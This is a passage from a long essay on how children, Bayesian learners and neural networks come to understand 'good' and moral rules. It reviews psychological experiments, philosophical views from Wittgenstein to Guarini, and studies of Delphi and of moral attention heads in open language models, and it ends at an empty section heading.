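| Objects added to the nine pimwits | Average height of everything called "pimwit" (inches) | Average cut-off for "tall" (inches) |
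|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00 | 7.19 |
| Four short pimwits | 3.85 | 5.44 |
| Four tall pimwits | 6.15 | 8.44 |
| Four short silver "tulvers" | 5.00 | 6.89 |
| The same silver objects, called "pimwits" | 3.85 | 5.69 |

The cut-off for "tall" changed with the set of objects, and an object's name determined whether it belonged to the set. Short silver objects lowered the cut-off when they were called pimwits, but had no reliable effect when they were called tulvers. Barner and Snedeker did not commit to a particular rule for setting the cut-off, but "roughly the tallest third" fits the results well. "Taller than average" fits badly, because the cut-off was always more than an inch above the average.

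The children were less sure about "short". Twenty-one of the 80 did not call the shortest pimwit short, and some insisted it was "small" or "little". Earlier studies also found that children usually master the positive word in such pairs first, but Rhine and colleagues found the reverse for "good" and "bad".

"Good" seems to work like "tall" only some of the time. A grower looking through a crate of badly bruised apples may call the least bruised ones good. But if every apple is rotten, none is good, whereas every child called the tallest pimwit tall. And although pimwits can't all be tall for pimwits, a whole crop of apples may be good in an excellent year.

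The children also knew what to measure, since "tall" always concerns height. If Barner and Snedeker had asked for the good pimwits, a child couldn't have known whether to judge them by height, colour or their flat foam hair. Just seeing more pimwits wouldn't have helped her, because she would have needed to know what people wanted pimwits for or to see which ones they praised.

With acts, a cut-off that moves with the examples can be a mistake. Suppose a child grows up among people who hit one another every day, and she comes to think a man who hits people once a week is good. We would say her examples had misled her. We would not say this about the children who saw additional short pimwits and lowered their cut-off, because that is the correct way to use "tall".

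### Is "good" first an interjection?

Wittgenstein thought that adults' exaggerated gestures and facial expressions were immensely important in teaching children words like "good". In his 1938 *Lectures on Aesthetics*, which survive in his students' notes, he said that children learn words such as "beautiful" and "fine" "roughly as interjections", and that they generally apply "good" to food first. He thought that a child learns to use the word in place of a gesture. According to one student's notes, he added that a child who didn't understand the gestures couldn't understand anything. He also said that if a visitor wanted to find a foreign tribe's word for "good", they would have to look for smiles, gestures, food and toys.

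Some of the evidence fits this. Families show approval and disapproval before their children can say much, and the two children that Cole Wright and Bartsch studied often used moral words to express feelings. The youngest children's failure in the picture study also fits, if they already said "good", because a two-year-old can exclaim "good!" over a biscuit without being able to say which of four strangers is doing something good. But they may have failed because they didn't understand the task. These studies don't establish whether children apply the word to food first.

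Other evidence shows that any stage in which children use these words only as interjections must be short. Children say that things are "not fair", whereas nobody says that something is "not ouch". From about two and a half, they also ask for reasons and give them. This evidence counts against anyone who concludes from Wittgenstein's remark that "good" is never more than an expression of feeling, though Wittgenstein himself said that the child's first language was only a rough approximation to an adult's.

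Transcripts are also a poor way to test his claim, because they leave out most gestures and tones of voice. To find out how much the words alone convey, Ramezani and colleagues trained simple statistical models on children's moral talk, then had them separate moral from non-moral sentences in adults' tweets, online comments and statements of social norms. Models that had learned word meanings only from family conversations were right between 49 and 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. These models were crude and represented each sentence as an average of its words, so a child might learn more from the same talk. Still, we would expect this result if children rely heavily on faces, voices and what happens next.

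### Changing what children hear

Another weakness of all this evidence about talk at home is that families chose what to say. If a child often calls hitting bad and her parents do too, she may have learned it from them, or they may all be reacting to how the baby cries when hit. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to tell different children different things.

In *The Impact of Testimony on Children's Moralization of Novel Actions*, Rottman, Young and Kelemen (2017) described to seven-year-olds unfamiliar things that a person might do to his own body or to something in nature, with no apparent victim. Children became more likely to judge these actions "wrong" after hearing adults express disgust or anger about them. So what adults say can affect a child's judgment even when the child sees no harm. But someone who has learned "wrong" must also be able to judge actions that no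 adult has commented on.

Nearly all these children were also learning English, mostly in North America or Britain. Dahl and Srinivasan report that most children everywhere think unprovoked violence is wrong, but that children in different cultures disagree about using force to defend one's honour or to obey an authority. Studies from a few countries could therefore give a fair picture of how children learn judgements that are shared across cultures, but a misleading one of how they learn judgements that vary between them.

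Barner and Snedeker proposed an experiment on "tall" that would be worth adapting to "good". Experimenters would tell young children that the tallest three quarters of trees are tall, and likewise for several other kinds of thing. If the children then called three quarters of the pimwits (unfamiliar objects) tall, they would have learned the cutoff from the examples. If they still chose about a third, they probably already had the rule. For "good", experimenters could vary which features the things adults praise have and how many things they praise, then ask the children about a kind of thing they had never seen.

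## How much can a few labelled cases reveal about a rule?

A child who has heard three acts called wrong could conclude that only very similar acts are wrong, or that many others are too. If she relies on a prototype or on stored cases, she will judge other acts by similarity. She may instead compare possible rules and favour those that make her examples most probable. Psychologists call this Bayesian concept learning, after Bayes' theorem, the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. With this account, we can calculate how much a few examples reveal, which depends on how the teacher chose them.

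### Two dice

Suppose a woman has a four-sided die numbered 1 to 4 and a ten-sided die numbered 1 to 10. She picks one out of her friend's sight, rolls it three times and reads out 2, 4 and 1. Either die could have produced this sequence, but the probability was 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64 with the four-sided die and 1/1000 with the ten-sided die. The rolls therefore favour the four-sided die by 1000 to 64, or about 15.6 to 1. If her friend initially thought she was equally likely to pick either die, he should now be 94 per cent sure that she picked the four-sided one.

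The same reasoning applies to a word. Let *h* be a hypothesis about which cases the word covers, and let |*h*| be the number of cases it covers. If a teacher draws *n* examples at random from the cases the word really covers, then

*P*(examples given *h*) = (1/|*h*|)ⁿ

provided that *h* covers all the examples. If it misses even one, the probability is zero, just as a single roll of 7 would rule out the four-sided die. Among the hypotheses that fit, the narrowest gains most, and its advantage grows with each example. In the dice game it is 2.5 to 1 after one roll, 6.25 to 1 after two and 15.6 to 1 after three. This is the size principle.

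The learner's earlier beliefs also matter. If the friend knew that the woman picks the ten-sided die nine times out of ten, the same three rolls would leave him only 63 per cent sure that she had picked the four-sided one. The probabilities he starts with are called priors.

*Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) used this approach to explain how people learn a word from one or a few examples. Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) quote the paper's example of a learner who hears the word "fep" only when people point at Dalmatians. If "fep" meant "dog", this would be "a suspicious coincidence". If one dog in twenty were a Dalmatian, three Dalmatians would favour the meaning "Dalmatian" over "dog" by 8,000 to 1.

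The size principle describes what a learner should conclude from a random sample, but people do not always reach that conclusion. Spencer and colleagues found that the preference for the narrow meaning did not hold when people saw the examples one after another instead of all together. *Learning multiple rules simultaneously*, a study of invented languages, found that being more specific did not make a rule easier for people to learn.

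### Causing and allowing

"Don't steal" forbids people to steal but does not require them to stop others from stealing. Moral rules are often like this, but parents seldom explain how far a rule extends, so it is not obvious how children learn it. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) proposed that the size principle could explain it. A rule against causing some outcome covers fewer cases than a rule against causing or allowing it, just as 1 to 4 covers fewer numbers than 1 to 10. By the size principle, a child whose parents object only to things she does should favour the narrower rule.

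In their experiments, people learned an unfamiliar rule from sample violations and then judged new cases. When every sample described an action that caused a certain outcome, participants counted other actions with such outcomes as violations, but not failures to prevent them. They extended the rule to omissions only if the samples included some.

Ayars and Nichols (2017) report in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* that one violation was enough to produce this pattern. The size principle does not easily explain that result. After one example, the narrow rule's advantage is the ratio of the two rules' sizes, which would be only 2 to 1 if people allowed an outcome about as often as they caused it. The ratio would be far larger if we counted everything that anyone ever fails to prevent, but there is no agreed way to count omissions. It seems more likely that the participants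 expected the narrow kind of rule before they saw any examples.

Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learn this expectation from earlier rules, though it could be innate. They call it an overhypothesis, a term they take from Nelson Goodman. Suppose someone has opened several bags of marbles and found that each contained only one colour. When he draws a green marble from a new bag, he will expect the rest to be green, because he has learned from the earlier bags that marbles in the same bag tend to match. Similarly, if most of the rules a child learns forbid something, she may come to expect that the next one will too.

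Ayars and Nichols tested this by changing which rules people learned first. In one study, some participants learned three rules against causing an outcome, and others learned three against allowing one. The second group were more likely to think a further rule also prohibited allowing its outcome. In another study, three rules against allowing outcomes had a larger effect than one such rule. In the last study, people who had read about laws that punish accidents were more likely to think a new rule covered accidents. These results show that earlier rules can change what people expect of a new one, but they don't establish that children acquire the original expectation this way.

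Applying the size principle to what parents say is also a problem, because the principle assumes that if a rule covered omissions too, they would turn up among the examples. A parent who notices when a child breaks a cup may not notice when she lets one fall that she could have caught. The child would then hear about few omissions whether or not the rule covered them, so she could not infer much from their absence.

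People do learn rules that cover omissions. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols’s Rational Rules*, points out that many everyday wrongs are omissions, such as unpaid debts, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays. May thinks Nichols can accept this, because a learner who hears about such cases should adopt a wider rule that covers them. But May also says that a theory of moral learning should explain wide rules as fully as narrow ones.

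The psychologist Jonathan Baron raised a different objection in *Learning social rules* (2016). He accepted that the participants' inferences made perfect sense for arbitrary rules, but he did not think moral rules should be arbitrary. Someone who asks what a rule is for may find that it serves its purpose badly, as a law with a loophole does. If a law lets men vote but not women, for example, it is hard to find a reasonable purpose of voting rights that applies only to men. A learner who applied the size principle to examples of voters under that law would correctly infer "men may vote", but she would still have to ask about the law's purpose to see what was wrong with it.

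### Hibbles and Glerks

A learner also has to work out whom a rule applies to. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that the Mbuti thought it wrong to steal from one another but fine to steal from villagers. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) describe a common explanation of such rules, that people are biased from an early age to tie rules to groups. They tested whether learners might instead infer a rule's scope from the examples they see.

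In one study, 480 adults learned about an island inhabited by two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About 35 per cent of each group wore ribbons. The adults watched a video that showed four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, each described with the words "This is against the rule." They then judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was also breaking the rule.

The experimenters varied the size of the group that the four examples came from. If the rule applied to everyone and the video picked offenders at random, all four would come from a group that made up 20 per cent of the island's population once in 625 times, compared with about two times in five for a group that made up 80 per cent. The four examples are therefore much stronger evidence of a narrow rule when the group is small. The table compares how often people applied the rule to the other group with the prediction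 for a learner who follows the size principle and starts with no preference between the two rules.

| Size of the group in the examples | Predicted | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the island | under 1% | 28% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | 29% | 48% |

People responded to group size in the right direction, but they applied the rule to the other group much more often than predicted. Partington and colleagues conclude that learners reason in a Bayesian way but start with a bias towards rules that apply to everyone.

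But a single bias of that kind does not fit the figures. If we treat each percentage as the probability that a typical learner gave to the wide rule, people in the 80 per cent condition must have started by thinking the wide rule about twice as likely as the narrow one. In the 50 per cent condition, they must have thought it ten times as likely, and in the 20 per cent condition more than 200 times. People had no reason to start with such different priors. They probably gave the four examples less weight than the size principle requires, or some of them ignored group size.

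The 120 children were aged five to eight. The seven- and eight-year-olds responded much as the adults did. When the examples came from the small group, they applied the rule to the other group 38 per cent of the time. The five- and six-year-olds did so 66 per cent of the time, and their judgements did not depend reliably on the size of the group. This counts against the view that children automatically tie rules to groups, at least when someone points to particular violations rather than making general remarks about what Hibbles do.

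### What people infer from silence

Even a complete list of a family's rules would leave out most of what a child might do. In *Unspoken Rules*, Nichols and Gaus (2018) studied how people fill the gaps. A learner might assume that anything not forbidden is allowed (the natural liberty principle) or that anything not permitted is forbidden (the residual prohibition principle). Nichols and Gaus predicted that the choice would depend on whether the teacher stated prohibitions or permissions, because a helpful teacher mentions the exceptions. For example, if mice may go almost anywhere, the teacher can save time by listing only the places they must avoid.

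*Underdetermination and Obligation Rules* (Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 80 adults, who read about a farm with four barns. Half read that mice were allowed to visit the red and yellow barns, and half read that mice must not visit them. Both groups then rated whether a mouse could visit the green barn, from 1 (not permissible) to 6 (permissible). The average rating was 1.9 in the group that read the permissions and 5.7 in the group that read the prohibitions.

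Children aged four to six heard a simpler version. After two prohibitions, 25 of 35 said it was okay to go into the green barn. After two permissions, 23 of 34 said it was not okay, though a majority of that size could be due to chance. Children and adults differed when the rules said that mice had to visit the first two barns. Another 40 adults tended to deny that the green barn was forbidden, whereas 23 of 33 children said it was not okay to go into it.

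People treat what a teacher leaves out as evidence. This could help a child who often hears "bad" but seldom hears "good", because she may assume that anything nobody criticises is all right. But an act can be all right without being good. Every act is either permitted or forbidden, whereas many are neither good nor bad, so a parent's silence is weaker evidence about whether an act is good than about whether it is permitted. The child may also reject the inference. Nichols and Gaus found that people were less ready to assume that an unmentioned action was allowed if it might do harm, which suggests that they already had views about what was bad.

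### Are the rules too simple?

Rules about ribbons and barns are much simpler than adult morality. John Mikhail, a legal scholar who thinks people have an innate moral grammar, made this one of his main objections to Nichols's book *Rational Rules* (2021). He argued that normal children acquire prohibitions of murder, assault, theft and fraud, along with excuses such as self-defence, duress, provocation and honest mistakes of fact. They also acquire principles that require comparing what someone did with what she could have done instead, for example to judge whether a risk was reasonable. Mikhail did not think Nichols had shown how anyone could learn all this by statistical inference from examples.

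Mikhail also observed that the theory assumes concepts such as agent, intention, cause and wrong, and Nichols admits this. Nichols aims to show how children could learn moral rules by statistical inference, but people who believe morality is innate usually argue that such learning is improbable, not impossible.

Nichols partly answers the charge of simplicity in *Rational rules*, which offers separate accounts of several features of moral rules, including why people expect a new rule to concern actions and why they believe in a principle of liberty. May describes how the book deals with one of the harder cases, the distinction between harm that someone intends and harm that she merely foresees. A pupil who makes a classmate cry to create a diversion intends the harm, while a pupil who sets off the fire alarm knowing that the noise will make the classmate cry may only foresee it. Outcomes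 that people intend are a subset of those they foresee, so the size principle can favour a rule that prohibits only the intended ones.

That answer works where one rule covers a subset of the cases another covers and the learner already has the concept that separates them. Self-defence also narrows the rule against hitting people, so a child might learn it in the same way if she had the idea of repelling an attack. Reasonable risk is harder to explain this way, because people have to weigh the harm an act might do against the good it might achieve, and no one has shown how a learner could get the right weighting from a few examples. Mikhail's objection still stands here, whether or not he is right that the missing structure is innate.

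### Learning whose welfare counts

Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, offer a Bayesian model in which a child mainly learns how much weight to give each person's interests. They point out that some societies see favouring relatives as corruption and others as a duty, so children must find out what weights the people around them think are right.

In the simplest version of the idea, someone deciding whether to help another person values the outcome at

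her own gain + *w* × the other person's gain

where *w* is the weight she gives to the other person's welfare. Suppose a mother gives up something worth 2 units to her in order to provide her brother with something worth 5. Since −2 + 5*w* must be at least zero, she gives her brother a weight of at least 0.4. If she won't make the same sacrifice for a stranger, she gives the stranger no more than 0.4. Her child can learn this by watching what she does, without hearing any act called good or bad.

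Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues assume that people base their weights on more abstract principles, such as giving more weight to relatives or to members of their own group, so the child doesn't have to learn a separate weight for every person. The child infers how strongly her mother holds each principle, and can then predict how her mother would treat a cousin neither of them has met. The same calculation extends to decisions that affect many people at once, so it applies more widely than a rule about ribbons. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues explored it through computer simulations and did not test whether children learn this way.

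They also distinguish learning other people's values from adopting them. In what they call external alignment, a learner moves her weights towards those of people she cares about. On its own, this would tend to average out the differences between people and could not explain how new moral ideas arise. So they add internal alignment, in which the learner changes her principles to fit her feelings about particular people. A learner who gives outsiders little weight may start to give them all more after becoming fond of one.

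May describes something similar in the rapid change in American attitudes towards gay people. Many Americans loved a child, friend or colleague who later came out, and had to reconcile that love with their disapproval of gay people in general. May argues that they were not simply correcting their view of a rule after seeing more examples of it. This seems right, but consistency alone does not explain why most of them kept the affection and gave up the disapproval, while some parents have done the opposite.

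Unlike someone who infers only what her teachers forbid, a learner of this kind can disagree with them. But she needs to know what counts as a gain. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues leave this open, allowing that welfare could include pleasure, knowledge, liberty or even purity. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025) reports a study in which 2,328 people made 13 choices between following a moral rule and weighing costs against benefits, and were told after each choice what had happened. People moved towards whichever approach had produced better consequences. To do so, they too had to be able to tell which consequences were better.

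### When the teacher grades whatever comes along

The size principle applies to what psychologists call strong sampling, where a teacher picks examples because they are instances of the concept. People who teach "good" often use weak sampling instead, labelling cases as they come up. A parent comments on whatever the child happens to do, and the grower may grade apples in the order they come off the tree.

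Suppose that, instead of rolling dice, a teacher shuffles ten cards numbered 1 to 10, turns over a 2, a 4 and a 1, and calls each of them "good". The rule may be that only cards up to 4 are good, or that all ten are. The chance of turning over these three cards is the same under either rule, because it depends on the shuffle, and both rules predict the label "good" for all three. The odds between the rules therefore do not change, whereas three rolls of the die changed them to 15.6 to 1. If the teacher turns over a 7, its label will show which rule is right.

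Deliberately choosing examples of "good" does not always help the learner if the teacher also chooses examples of "bad". Suppose there are ten cards numbered 1 to 10, the good ones are either 1 to 4 or 1 to 6, and the rest are bad. The teacher draws three times from the good cards and three times from the bad ones, putting each card back. Her good draws are all 4 or lower, and her bad draws are all 7 or higher. The probability of these draws is (1/4)³ × (1/6)³ if there are four good cards and six bad ones, and (1/6)³ × (1/4)³ if there are six good and four bad. These are equal, so the preference for a narrow "good" and the preference for a narrow "bad" cancel out. They won't always cancel exactly, but a learner who applies the size principle to one word must also apply it to the other.

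People seem to learn differently when they see two categories rather than one. Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues compared the two situations in *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions* (2019). When people saw examples of only one category, extra examples within the same range made them less willing to include items outside it, as the size principle predicts. When they saw examples of two, extra examples of one category made them more willing to put doubtful items in it. The stored-case account predicts the second result, because each extra example of a category adds to a new item's total similarity to that category. So more examples of good acts might widen a child's idea of goodness if she hears about bad acts too.

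It is less certain whether people notice how a teacher picks examples. Xu and Tenenbaum showed learners three objects that shared a name and a detailed appearance. In one version the teacher chose the second and third objects, and in the other the learner guessed them and the teacher confirmed the guesses. People were much more likely to restrict the name to objects of exactly that kind when the teacher chose, though only 14 adults took part. Lewis and Frank (2016), in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, repeated the experiment five times. In the first attempt, which analysed 195 adults, the effect was about a ninth as large and could have been due to chance. Over all five, the effect was real but substantially smaller than the original. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the size principle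 more often when they knew that someone had drawn the examples from the category, but not consistently.

When the grower grades whatever apples arrive, the worker can use the examples only to rule out hypotheses. If grading by redness and grading by firmness both fit all six apples, his relative confidence in the two should not change. If he thought redness was three times as likely as firmness to matter, he should still think so after six apples, or after sixty in which the two features rise together. And if it never occurs to him that sweetness might count, graded apples alone will not lead him to grade by sweetness, however many he sees.

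The worker can bring better hypotheses to the task, however. If he has sorted pears and plums for the same grower and found that colour never mattered, he has reason to doubt that redness matters for apples. Someone who has learned what makes knives, chairs and umbrellas good might form a more general overhypothesis, that the features that matter are those that help a thing do what people want it for. This is close to what Geach thought "good" meant. It would give the worker a reason to find out what the customers do with the apples. It would be less useful to a child judging acts, because acts have no agreed purpose.

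## What do neural networks learn from labelled moral cases?

Nobody can look inside the grower's worker to see which rule he learned from the apples. An artificial neural network is easier to examine, because researchers can choose every example it learns from and read every number inside it. But philosophers became interested in networks because they can learn to sort new cases without anyone giving them a rule, and some philosophers thought that people might learn right and wrong the same way.

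### Churchland on prototypes

A network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit sends a number to units in the next layer, and every connection multiplies that number by a weight. During training, a program compares the network's answer for each example with the right answer and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the network may classify examples that were not in its training data.

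In *Toward a Cognitive Neurobiology of the Moral Virtues*, the philosopher Paul Churchland (1998) used a network that recognises faces as his model of moral knowledge. The activity of the network's middle layer is a point in a space with one dimension for each unit. Training divides this space into a region for faces and a region for other things, and divides the face region into areas for men and women. Churchland proposed that moral learning divides a similar space in the brain into morally significant and insignificant acts, then into bad and praiseworthy ones, and then into kinds such as lying and stealing. On this account, someone who sees an act as theft has brain activity close to a learned prototype of theft. Two people arguing about abortion are each trying to move the other's brain activity towards a different prototype, one by describing a clutch of cells and the other by describing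 a tiny person.

In *Rules*, Churchland later offered evidence that moral competence doesn't depend on consulting rules. His relative Aunt Betty had a stroke that destroyed her ability to use or understand language, but she still comforted crying children and shared out pastries fairly. Basketball players and pianists can't put most of their skill into words either. These examples show that a person can act well without formulating a rule at the time. They are weaker evidence about learning, because Aunt Betty had heard people talk about right and wrong for decades before her stroke. The argument from patterns can establish only that there is a finite procedure for reaching verdicts, and a network's weights are such a procedure.

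Churchland had no network trained on moral cases, and he labelled his diagram of moral space "conjectural". He warned that a narrow or skewed set of examples would give a learner distorted categories. But the program that trains a network treats the labels as correct, so if the teacher labelled slavery wrongly, more training on the same labels will not reveal the error.

### Jack and Jill

Dancy had held that people don't need principles to learn right from wrong, and he suggested that neural networks might show how such learning works. Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor in Canada, built neural networks to test this suggestion.

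*Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* (Wallach, 2007) describes a neural network that Guarini trained on 22 short cases labelled permissible or impermissible. For example, he labelled it permissible for Jack to kill Jill when innocent lives are saved, but impermissible when Jack makes a lot of money. The network did fairly well on 38 further cases. However, it could become biased against men or women unless the training cases showed Jack and Jill doing the same things and getting the same verdicts. The killer's sex was then a descriptive correlate, like redness in the apples.

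*Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences* (Guarini, 2013) describes a larger version. Each case named an agent, an act and the other person, and usually one or more motives or consequences. The cases used two people, two acts (killing and allowing to die), six motives and eight consequences. Guarini gave each of these its own pattern of eight numbers and fed the patterns into the network one at a time. For example, the network might receive "Jill", "kills", "Jack" and "to make money". A middle layer of 24 units built up a representation of the case, and another 24 units stored that layer's previous state so that the network could take account of earlier phrases. Networks with this kind of memory are called recurrent. A single output unit had to produce 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one.

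Guarini trained this network on 59 cases and tested it on another 267. When he plotted how its middle layer represented all 326, the permissible cases lay on one side of the main dimension and the impermissible ones on the other. The training set included only four cases in which someone kills to be free of an imposed burden, all labelled impermissible, and the network classified all 33 new cases of this type as impermissible. It also trained on four cases in which someone allows another person to die for that reason, and it classified all 33 new cases of that type as permissible.

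The network could therefore judge new combinations of familiar phrases, but it could not have judged a lie, because none of its inputs stood for lying. The phrases also contained moral judgments that someone had already made, such as who counted as innocent and what counted as revenge.

### Surveyable standards

Guarini thought his network had learned what philosophers call contributory standards. "Killing counts against an act" is a contributory standard, and it can be true even if something else outweighs the killing. In the version Guarini preferred, the direction of the contribution is fixed but its size may vary. Killing always counts against an act, for example, but planning might make a murder worse and make killing in a just war less bad by keeping it within limits.

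A standard may also need a list of conditions under which it applies. Guarini (2010), in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, called such a list surveyable if a person could use it as a premise when deciding what to do. How long a surveyable list can be is an empirical question. Guarini gave a principle filling 1,000 encyclopaedia volumes as an example of one that is too long, and thought that even a single volume would probably be too long.

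To find out what the network had learned about killing to escape a burden, Guarini tested the act and its result separately. The network classified "Jill kills Jack", with no motive or consequence, as impermissible. He then replaced the act with a pattern of numbers new to the network, leaving only the result that Jill was free of an imposed burden, and the network classified this as permissible. He inferred that killing counted against an act, that relief from a burden counted in its favour, and that killing carried more weight.

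In one case, Jill kills Jack to be free of a burden, which spares her nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network classified this as impermissible, but its middle layer placed the case closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, on a measure of distance that accounts for each group's spread. Guarini had modelled such cases on Judith Thomson's comparison between abortion after rape and disconnecting yourself from a violinist whom kidnappers have attached to your kidneys. He suggested that a similar mismatch could explain why some people condemn abortion after rape yet find the comparison persuasive, and sometimes change their minds.

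These results are a problem for Dancy's particularism, which rejects contributory standards. Treating killing-to-escape-a-burden as an indivisible whole, as a defender might, wouldn't explain why adding killing to a case reliably moved it towards the impermissible end of the main dimension, or why adding relief from a burden moved it the other way. And if features had no usual direction outside the particular cases in which they occurred, the network could only have stored each verdict separately, with nothing to carry over to new cases, and it plainly did better than that.

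Dancy's own view is more moderate. He allows that a feature can have a default direction, which other features may reverse, and thinks only departures from the default need explaining. Guarini replied with a story about people trapped in a cave by a large man stuck in its only exit. Depending on the version, they can escape by killing him, by injuring him gravely or by asking him to move. Even if all three are permissible, killing him seems morally closer to injuring him than to asking him. That is hard to understand if saving everyone cancels what is bad about killing. So killing still counts against the act, as it does by default, but people who thought this had been cancelled still need an explanation of why it hasn't.

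The cave story is a good argument, but the network adds less to it than Guarini suggests. He supplied the labels, and a network trained on different labels could have learned reversals. For example, it could have learned that returning what you borrowed is good unless the lender had stolen it. Let *r* be 1 if someone returns the item and 0 if not, and let *s* be 1 if the lender had stolen it and 0 if not. If a middle unit *h* is 1 when *r* + *s* is greater than 1.5 and 0 otherwise, and the output is *r* − 2*h*, then returning an honest lender's property scores 1 and returning stolen goods to the thief scores −1. The training method may also have favoured separate contributions, because Guarini gave the network verdicts on each case while it was still receiving the case's phrases.

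The cases involved only two acts and fourteen motives and consequences, so it would be surprising if the network had needed a list of conditions too long to survey. Guarini called his analysis preliminary, and he agreed with Dancy that the force of a reason often depends on other features of the case. But his experiments show that a learner with no explicit principles may still have learned something that we can state as principles, so Dancy can't assume that a successful network supports his view.

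### From Delphi to current models

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, used labelled cases on a much larger scale. They trained a language model called Delphi on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements of everyday situations. Delphi classified killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong. It gave the expected verdict on 92.8 per cent of unseen examples from the collection, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3, a leading language model of the time without this training.

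Jiang and colleagues described Delphi as a descriptive model, which predicts people's ethical judgements. It learned what people think is good, so a high score isn't evidence that those people are right. Some of its answers were odd even as predictions. According to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Can a Machine Learn Morality?*, the psychologist Joseph Austerweil found that Delphi approved of killing one person to save 100 others but not to save 101.

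Later models can also identify which considerations matter. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) asked models to write marking schemes for analyses of 100 moral dilemmas and compared these with schemes by professional philosophers. Three leading models captured 83.6 to 89.0 per cent of the philosophers' points. When the same models discussed the dilemmas instead, they scored only 68 to 72 per cent on the philosophers' schemes, so their ordinary answers did not show everything they could identify. However, Zhu and Lazar also cite a finding that irrelevant emotional context can shift models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even when the case is fairly clear.

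### One mechanism for many standards

A model that can judge theft, bad manners and ugly buildings might have learned a separate skill for each, or something common to all of them. To find out which, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, examined the internals of 14 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. These models are small by current standards, with 1 to 14 billion weights, and anyone can download and inspect them.

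Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of short phrases in which changing one to three words made the thing described better or worse. Five people who didn't know the study's purpose rated the pairs, and the researchers kept the 227 on which the raters largely agreed.

| What the pair is about | Number of pairs | Better | Worse | Rest of the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 80 | comforting | mocking | a crying child |
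| Prudence | 37 | inspecting | forgetting | the tent before a camping trip |
| Etiquette | 22 | greeting | avoiding | the host at a party |
| Aesthetics | 24 | trimming | hacking | the hedges at a mansion |
| Evidence | 24 | verifying | trusting | a surprising statistic |
| No one's conduct | 40 | steady rain | severe drought | the harvest after a season of this |

Liga and colleagues had each model continue a sentence such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground is", with or without "morally" at the end. They scored each phrase by adding the probabilities the model gave to 14 favourable words, such as "good" and "justified", and subtracting those of 14 unfavourable ones. The difference between the two phrases' scores measured how strongly the model preferred the better one.

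Liga and colleagues then looked for the components responsible. Language models contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. For each head, they ran the model on the worse phrase but copied in that head's output from the better phrase, and recorded how much the verdict changed. They had already used a separate set of moral pairs to pick out the ten heads in each model that seemed most specialised in moral judgements.

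These heads were not specialised in morality. With "morally" in the sentence, their share of the total effect was the same for moral pairs as for pairs about prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and evidence (a ratio of 1.00, with a confidence interval from 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90. When the sentence included "morally", disabling the heads removed a median of 23 per cent of the preference on moral pairs and 28 per cent on the other four kinds. On 400 moral scenarios written by other researchers, disabling the heads removed 37 to 39 per cent of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios, whereas disabling ten random heads removed 1 to 3 per cent.

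In another test, Liga and colleagues calculated the average difference between a model's internal states for acceptable and unacceptable phrases, using only the non-moral standards. In all 14 models, adding this difference to the internal state made the verdicts more favourable for every kind of pair, including the moral ones.

The models could still tell the standards apart. Liga and colleagues showed them five example sentences with the kinds of label to use, then asked them to complete "is a matter of" after each phrase. For 81 to 92 per cent of the prompts, the models gave the highest probability to the standard the human raters had chosen, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Five examples are too few to teach a model the difference between manners and morals, so they must have shown it how to express a distinction it had already learned. Similarly, a child who knows what "hurt" means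 may need only one scolding to see why an act was bad.

Another test used pairs of situations with almost the same wording, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt and driving off without fastening your own. In 84 per cent of pairs, the models gave more probability to moral words for the version that endangered someone else, so they were responding to more than the topic of the sentence.

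### Is that a concept of good?

The study is evidence that, at least in these models, the uses of "good" don't each require their own mechanism. If they did, we would expect different heads to matter for theft and for bad hedge-trimming. The results resemble Hare's division between the commending common to all uses of "good" and the criteria that vary. They also fit Geach's idea of a single function that takes different kinds of thing. We can't use them to decide between the two philosophers, because both expected something general along with something specific.

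But the models may be using something broader than goodness across standards. Liga and colleagues wrote extra pairs in which something pleasant or unpleasant happens to a person and nobody's conduct is in question, such as winning or losing a village raffle. Without the word "morally", the ten heads accounted for the same share of the effect on these pairs as on those about prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and evidence. A learner who had noticed only which events people welcome might show the same result. Such a learner need not rely only on the pleasantness of single words, because the worse phrase about statistics contains "trusting", which is a nicer word than "verifying".

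The shared heads may also have more to do with producing words like "good" and "bad" than with judging. When Liga and colleagues asked the models to choose between the two phrases by answering A or B, they still picked the better one in about 90 per cent of pairs. But disabling the ten heads did more damage than disabling any of the random sets in only six or seven of the 14 models. Similarly, if a packing shed used one machine to stamp grades on apples and pears, breaking it would stop both kinds of grading but wouldn't show how the inspectors judge fruit.

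The study also did not test whether the models' verdicts were correct, beyond agreeing with the raters, or whether the models could work out what makes an unfamiliar kind of thing good. The models had learned most of what they knew by predicting ordinary text, in which all the uses of "good" are mixed together. In most cases, training them to follow instructions changed the pattern across heads only slightly.

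### What models learn from human ratings

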